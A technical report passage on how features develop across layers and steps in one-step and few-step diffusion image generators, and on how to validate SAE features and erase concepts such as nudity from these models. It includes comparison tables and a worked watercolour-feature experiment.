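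*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a one-step image generator with 36 transformer layers. A linear projection was trained on every layer of the frozen network to predict the final latent image. Predictions from the early layers showed coarse structure and those from later layers showed fine detail, which the paper compares to a diffusion model's iterative process. However, the projections were trained to minimise squared error, which favours a blurry average wherever information is missing. An early layer could therefore appear to make a coarse sketch when its activations only allow a rough guess about the final image.

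Asiimwe and colleagues instead applied the model's own output layer $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the activations $h_i$ after each layer $i$. In a flow model this gives a velocity, and from that an implied clean image:

$$v_i = W_{\mathrm{out}}(h_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_0^{\,i}=x_t-t\,v_i.$$

In one-step FLUX.1[schnell], the implied image moved gradually towards the final picture. A linear projection trained only on the last layer showed nearly the same progression, but a random projection stayed far from the final picture until the last few layers, so not every linear map produces this progression.

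Getting closer to the final image could still happen without anything like denoising. To test for this, the team tried to describe each implied image as a mixture of the final image and the starting noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde{x}_0^{\,i}\approx \alpha_i\,\tilde{x}_0^{\,L}+\sigma_i\,\epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the last layer and the two coefficients are the same for all images. For MeanFlow, the error on new images averaged about 10% of the error from using the final image alone. For a drifting model it was 47%. Drifting models are one-step generators trained to match a distribution of images without any task defined by noise levels, and the starting noise had almost no identifiable part in their intermediate images.

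Still, the order across layers doesn't exactly match the order across timesteps. On the straight path used to train a flow model, both coefficients lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. After the fourth of MeanFlow's 12 blocks, they were 2.18 and −6.04. The implied image therefore contains the starting noise with its sign reversed and greatly magnified, which never occurs in a partly denoised image, so the fourth block doesn't correspond to any particular timestep.

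MeanFlow was trained from scratch, so it also shows that a network can develop this progression without a many-step teacher. A layerwise order in a distilled model therefore need not have come from the teacher's timesteps. The contrast with the drifting model suggests that training on noise levels may produce the order, but the two models were trained with different objectives, so one comparison can't isolate the cause.

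### Layers within steps

With four steps, the order across layers exists alongside the order across time. Asiimwe and colleagues found a separate progression inside each pass of FLUX.1[schnell] and of SANA-Sprint, another distilled transformer.

In *DifFRACT*, the number of connections from each layer also depends on the step. For image features in block 12 of FLUX.1[schnell] (numbered from zero), *DifFRACT* reports how many connections in each graph started in each earlier block. By the last step, most connections from the image stream started in blocks 0 and 1 or blocks 4 to 7, while blocks 2 and 3 contributed almost nothing at any step. Connections from the text stream fell sharply in the early blocks and more slowly in the deeper ones. These counts don't distinguish composition from style, so they can't directly test Surkov and colleagues' order, but they show that a block's contribution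 can change between steps and that neighbouring blocks can differ in ways that a smooth progression would not predict.

In MeanFlow, the order across layers reverses when the model runs in several steps. Each pass except the last must then produce an image that still contains noise. The middle layers imply a cleaner image than the pass should output, and the later layers add noise back. A feature near the end of such a pass might therefore help restore noise rather than produce texture.

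Asiimwe and colleagues explain this detour through the flow equations. If a model takes one step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $r$, the result is

$$x_r=\frac{r}{t}\,x_t+\left(1-\frac{r}{t}\right)\hat{x}_0.$$

For a step from 1 to 0.75, the output is three-quarters the noisy input and one-quarter the estimated clean image $\hat{x}_0$. The output depends on that estimate whatever noise level the step ends at, so the network may compute the clean image first and then mix noise back in. The same equation holds for an ordinary many-step flow model, so its layers may also progress towards a clean image within each pass. If they do, few-step training would not be the source of the pattern.

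### Why a layer is not a step

A many-step model uses the same weights at every step, while each layer has its own. Asiimwe and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the 24 blocks of a MeanFlow model with one block that runs 24 times. FID rose from 4.0 to 11.7, or to 4.9 after further training. The shared block also needed its position in the sequence as an input. In a similar test on small images, removing that input more than doubled the FID. So layers can be made to work somewhat like steps, but what a layer does still depends on its position.

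*A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer* (2026) uses the same analogy, treating the 28 layers of the one-step model FreeFlow as 28 steps of a numerical solver, and trains one shared block to replace them. The analogy is a design assumption, so it is not evidence about how content develops in the original layers.

For validating features, the lack of feedback between steps matters more than the weights. In SDXL, stripes added by up.0.1 at step 10 become part of the image that down.2.1 receives at step 11. That block could then respond by giving a cat the body of a tiger. In one-step Turbo, down.2.1 has already run by the time up.0.1 adds anything, so style cannot influence composition in this way.

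Each block also runs only once in a one-step generator, so researchers can't separate its position from its timing. In SDXL, a researcher can apply the same edit to up.0.1 at step 5 and at step 15. In one-step Turbo, applying the edit later means applying it to a different block, where the same vector may have a different meaning. If an edit to down.2.1 changes the layout and an edit to up.0.1 changes the texture, the difference could come from what the blocks have learned or from how many layers follow them.

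A U-Net's skip connections carry information to up.0.0 without passing it through mid.0, so its layers don't form a simple chain. This may be one reason editing mid.0 has such subtle effects. It also means mid.0 is not a middle stage of generation in the way step 25 of 50 is.

### How to tell inheritance from distillation

To settle the question, an experiment would apply the same features to the teacher and the student, in the same blocks and with the same prompts and starting noise. This is feasible because Turbo's SAE vectors already work in SDXL. The experiment could edit down.2.1 and up.0.1 features at every step of 25-step SDXL, four-step Turbo and one-step Turbo, with strengths adjusted so that the edits change the picture by the same overall amount. It would then measure how far objects move and, when they stay in place, how much the style changes.

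The difference between the two blocks should grow as the number of steps falls if distillation moves the order from timesteps into layers, and stay about the same if Turbo inherited the order from SDXL. If the difference grows between SDXL and four-step Turbo but not between four-step and one-step Turbo, which have identical weights, that would suggest that the training or guidance caused the growth.

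For transformers, a comparison between the student's layers and the teacher's layers is missing. Asiimwe and colleagues compared the layers of FLUX.1[schnell] with the sampling steps of FLUX.1[dev]. Applying dev's output layer after each of its blocks, within a single step, would show whether dev already has the same progression across its layers. This requires no new training, and repeating it at several noise levels would show whether the progression changes during sampling.

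## How can a feature be validated in a one-step generator?

In a one-step generator, researchers can still vary the feature, its strength, its position and the prompt. To learn when the feature acts, however, they have to use longer runs of the same student, its teacher, or images with noise added by hand. Researchers have tried most of these methods in some form, but they have rarely applied them to SAE features and scored the results.

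| Substitute | What it tests | What it misses | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls within one pass | Whether the effect needs this vector in this place | Any effect of time | Comparisons with neurons and other features |
| Paired prompts, same noise | Whether the feature accounts for a difference between two pictures | Time, and anything the pictures share | Yes, in SDXL Turbo |
| Timed edits in the teacher | When the teacher responds to the vector | Whether the student works in the same order | Example pictures from SDXL |
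| Student run at two or four steps | When a longer run of the same network responds | What happens inside the single pass | Timed edits in four-step FLUX.1[schnell], without a one-step comparison |
| Real images noised to chosen levels | Whether the feature depends on the noise level | Feedback between steps | Output directions, but apparently not SAE features |
| Handover between teacher and student | Which part of the run determines a property | Which feature is responsible | Variety of images, but apparently not features |

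### Controls within one pass

An edit to the activations might turn a photograph into a watercolour because of its direction, or because any change of that size blurs the picture. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same positions distinguishes these explanations. A few are enough, because in the 1,280 dimensions of SDXL Turbo's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about ±0.03 with any given feature, so it is unlikely to contain much of the watercolour feature.

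An unrelated feature is a stricter control than a random vector, because the network may respond weakly to directions it seldom uses. The SAE vectors for Turbo all have length one, so adding any two of them at equal strength changes the activations by the same amount.

RIEBench, the feature-transfer benchmark of Surkov and colleagues, compares features with neurons and whole activations but includes no random vectors. *DifFRACT* comes closer to the stricter control. It compared, at a matched budget, ways of choosing which features to edit to overcome FLUX.1[schnell]'s tendency to give objects their usual colour. Editing features from the attribution graph corrected the colour more often than editing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than editing features that were merely active at the same time. These runs used four steps, but the same comparison would work with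 one.

Researchers need to run such controls on the student itself, because it may react more strongly to disturbances than its teacher does. *Haste Makes Waste?* added small random disturbances to noised images and measured how much the model's output changed relative to the size of the disturbance. SD3.5 Turbo's output changed 1.8 times as much as its teacher's, and FLUX.1[schnell]'s changed 4.8 times as much as FLUX.1[dev]'s. The SCFM student of FLUX.1[dev], which is only lightly distilled, was no more sensitive than FLUX.1[dev]. The experiment disturbed the input and the weights but not the internal activations, so it only suggests that feature edits behave the same way.

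Researchers can also test a feature by moving the edit to another part of the picture, since a texture feature should change whichever area it is added to. Moving the edit to another block of the network is a weaker control, because the same vector may represent something else there.

Suppressing a feature can give a misleading negative result. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that suppressing one feature in down.2.1 removed nudity from SDXL Turbo's pictures. But suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches left a church in the picture. Each of those features may still contribute to churches, since the others can make up for its loss.

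### Evidence about time from other runs

Applying the edit at different denoising steps in the teacher, SDXL, is the most direct way to learn whether a feature's effect can depend on time. SDXL already responds to SDXL Turbo's vectors, so the experiment mainly needs more prompts and a scoring method. But the result would apply to SDXL, and the student, SDXL Turbo, may use the same vector differently.

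Running the student for more steps avoids that problem, but the number of steps can change how often a concept appears even without an edit. When Xiahou and colleagues prompted unedited SDXL Turbo for pictures in the style of Van Gogh, a classifier failed to find the style in 58% of the one-step images, compared with 8% of the four-step images. Each edited run therefore needs to be compared with an unedited run that has the same number of steps. Suppressing a style is also a poor test if the model seldom produces that style without the edit.

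Noising photographs gives control over the noise level without a denoising run, but the results are only sound at levels the student was trained on. *Haste Makes Waste?* noised real images to levels drawn evenly from the whole scale and compared each model's predictions with and without the word "nudity" in the prompt, taking the difference as the model's direction for the concept. The student's and teacher's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.30 for SD3.5 Turbo and 0.64 for the SCFM student. These similarities may partly reflect noise levels the students were not trained on.

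The paper concludes that distillation degrades the direction. That may be right, but if SD3.5 Turbo was trained at only four noise levels, like SDXL Turbo, most of these inputs were unlike any it saw in training. Repeating the measurement at the trained levels would show how much this affects the result. Guidance also contributes, since raising dev's guidance strength from 1 to 3.5 made its direction 3.6 times as long. These are directions in the model's output, so the low similarity doesn't contradict the finding that vectors inside the network carry over.

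Gandikota and Bau ran a hybrid in which SDXL makes the first step and the distilled student makes the rest. A researcher could extend this into a handover test of a feature, editing the feature only in SDXL's part or only in the student's part. The test is unsuitable for a student trained only on pure noise, because the student has to take a partly denoised image as input.

### Removing concepts from few-step generators

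Concept removal changes a model so that it no longer draws something its developer wants to exclude. Methods designed for many-step generation have mostly worked less well on few-step generators, even after researchers refitted them. The number of steps is not the only reason.

ESD, a widely used method, fine-tunes a model so that the concept's name pushes the prediction away from the concept. It trains on partly denoised images from the model's own runs, but in a one-step run the only input is pure noise. Xiahou and colleagues fitted ESD to SDXL Turbo separately for one and four steps. They compared it with UCE, which edits the text-related weights by a formula, ConceptPrune, which deletes neurons, and their own version of SAeUron. Their new method, ConceptACP, uses SAE features to construct a corrected output for one block, then trains the block to produce it. The table gives the percentage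 of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes.

| Method | SDXL, 30 steps | SDXL Turbo, 4 steps | SDXL Turbo, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | Not given | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| ESD | 41.6 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| UCE | 45.0 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 77.9 | 45.0 | 38.8 |
| SAeUron | 42.1 | 22.9 | 43.7 |
| ConceptACP | 89.2 | 69.1 | 80.0 |

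ESD had no measurable effect at one step. Its four-step average overstates its effect, because it comes mostly from a score of 83% for parachutes, and those images had turned abstract and cartoonish. The other three concepts averaged 10%.

SAeUron did about as badly on 30-step SDXL as on one-step Turbo, so having fewer steps can't be the main problem. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model it was designed for, it scored 97%, but with an FID of 267, which suggests badly damaged images. The suppression strength or other details of the new version may be causing the problem.

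ConceptACP was trained on one-step runs, and its effect persisted in example runs of up to 30 steps. Xiahou and colleagues consider this consistent with early steps being important. But the retrained block remains in the network at every step, so the result doesn't show that changing the early steps is enough. Restoring the original block after the first step would test that.

*Haste Makes Waste?* tested removal on other models, after searching for suitable settings for each one. It reports that every method left more nudity in the students than in their teachers. The students also produced more nudity before removal, so the next table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the share of images that a detector flagged (calculated for this report). EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method designed for flow models.

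| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1[dev] | SCFM student of dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66% | 53% | 78% | 74% |
| EraseAnything | 39% | 7% | 68% | 50% |
| UCE | 24% | 30% | 18% | 15% |

The two fine-tuning methods became less effective after distillation. UCE, which doesn't use a denoising run, worked about equally well on students and teachers, though not very well on either. The problem therefore seems to be fine-tuning on the student, rather than the student being unable to respond. In support of this, an EraseAnything adapter trained on the teacher and inserted into the student came closer to the teacher's result than one trained on the student.

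The same paper then adapted the approach to few-step models. Its method, DICE, adds noise to images made by the student, at levels drawn evenly from the whole scale instead of the few levels in the student's own run. It also penalises departures from the original student's predictions. The share of flagged images fell from 32% to 3% in SD3.5 Turbo and from 23% to 5% in schnell. When the team used images from the student's own run instead, image quality fell in both models, while removal became slightly stronger in Turbo and weaker in schnell. Spreading the noise levels therefore helped preserve the rest of the picture more reliably than it helped remove the concept.

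None of these comparisons tests a method aimed at particular steps on its own. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks the unfinished image at timesteps 0.8T and 0.4T of a T-step run, using the same fractions for any T. With four steps these positions would need rounding, and with one step there is no unfinished image to check. Lei and Yao vary the strength of their feature suppression over SDXL's 50 steps, with weights that average one. In a one-step run the only weight would have to be one, so the strength could not vary. Xiahou and colleagues describe TRACE as restricted to later denoising steps, but they did not test it.

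### A worked example: watercolour

The following protocol is an illustration that nobody has run. Suppose an SAE trained on one-step SDXL Turbo has a feature in up.0.1 that is most active on watercolour paintings. Researchers want to know whether it controls the watercolour look and, if so, when.

Researchers first fix the vector, the block and the range of strengths, using prompts that they then exclude from the test. The test needs new prompts because a search through many features will turn up some that look right by chance. *DifFRACT* inspected about 2,000 features in its search. The test set has 50 subjects, such as a harbour or a cat on a chair, each with four starting noises. Each subject appears both without a style and as "a watercolour painting". This gives 200 images per condition, so the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because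 images of the same subject are related.

The runs are:

- One-step Turbo without an edit, on both sets of prompts.
- One-step Turbo with the feature added to the plain prompts and suppressed on the watercolour prompts.
- The same edits with ten random vectors and with five unrelated features, including one for another soft-looking style.
- Four-step Turbo with the feature added at each step separately and at all four, using the same fresh noise as the unedited run.
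- SDXL with the feature added in five windows of five steps, and with opposite signs in the two guidance passes.
- The four-step and SDXL edits again with a feature for an object, to check for a double dissociation.
- Turbo on real watercolours and photographs of similar subjects, noised to its four training levels. The prompt is empty, so the highest level (pure noise) serves only as a baseline.
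- A handover from SDXL to Turbo, with the feature added before the handover in one run and after it in another.

Three raters who don't know the condition label each picture as watercolour, another kind of art, photograph or unclear. They also record whether the subject has changed. *DifFRACT* also used fixed labels, and its raters agreed with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A vision-language model can label the full set if its labels agree with human labels on a sample.

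Some of the LPIPS distance from the unedited image is intended, because a watercolour should look different from a photograph. The researchers should therefore compare conditions with similar LPIPS distances, and use object outlines to check whether the composition has changed.

Different accounts of the feature predict different results:

| Account | One-step Turbo | Four-step Turbo, one step edited | SDXL, five steps edited |
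|---|---|---|---|
| Time makes no difference | Watercolour appears | Similar effect at every step | Similar effect in every window |
| Style forms early, with the layout | Watercolour appears | Step 1 works best | First window works best |
| Style forms in the middle | Watercolour appears | Step 2 or 3 works best | A middle window works best |
| Style forms late, as texture | Watercolour appears | Step 4 works best | Last window works best |
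| Any strong push looks like paint | Watercolour appears, with random vectors too | Random vectors work too | Random vectors work too |

The one-step column can rule out the last explanation but can't distinguish between the other four. The longer runs can distinguish between them if the edit is equally strong relative to the activations at each step.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each result supports a fairly narrow sentence:

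| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Adding the feature works in one pass and the controls do not | "Adding this direction gives one-step Turbo's pictures a watercolour look" |
| Suppressing it also removes the look, and the subject stays the same | "This direction controls watercolour texture in one pass" |
| The feature separates real watercolours from photographs at a trained noise level | "In Turbo, this feature distinguishes watercolours from photographs at this noise level" |
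| One step of four-step Turbo responds most | "In four-step Turbo, this direction changes style most at step 2" (or whichever it is) |
| SDXL's middle windows respond most, while the object feature works best early | "In SDXL, this direction changes style mainly in the middle of denoising, later than this feature changes objects" |
| An edit made in SDXL survives the handover | "Turbo preserves a watercolour look introduced by SDXL before the handover" |

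"Watercolour is decided in the middle of denoising" goes further than any of these because it covers the style in general, while the experiment tests one direction in one block. "Decided" also implies that later steps can't change the style. Supporting the claim for SDXL would require testing several watercolour features, editing the other influential blocks, and showing that late edits fail even at higher strengths. The claim is meaningless for one-step Turbo, which has no middle step.

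If the feature has no visible effect in SDXL, the researchers can conclude only that it had none with the prompts, strengths and guidance settings they tested. A watercolour adapter that already works in both models would be a useful check. If the adapter changes the style and the feature does not, the raters and prompts are probably adequate, and the problem is the feature or how the researchers edited it.
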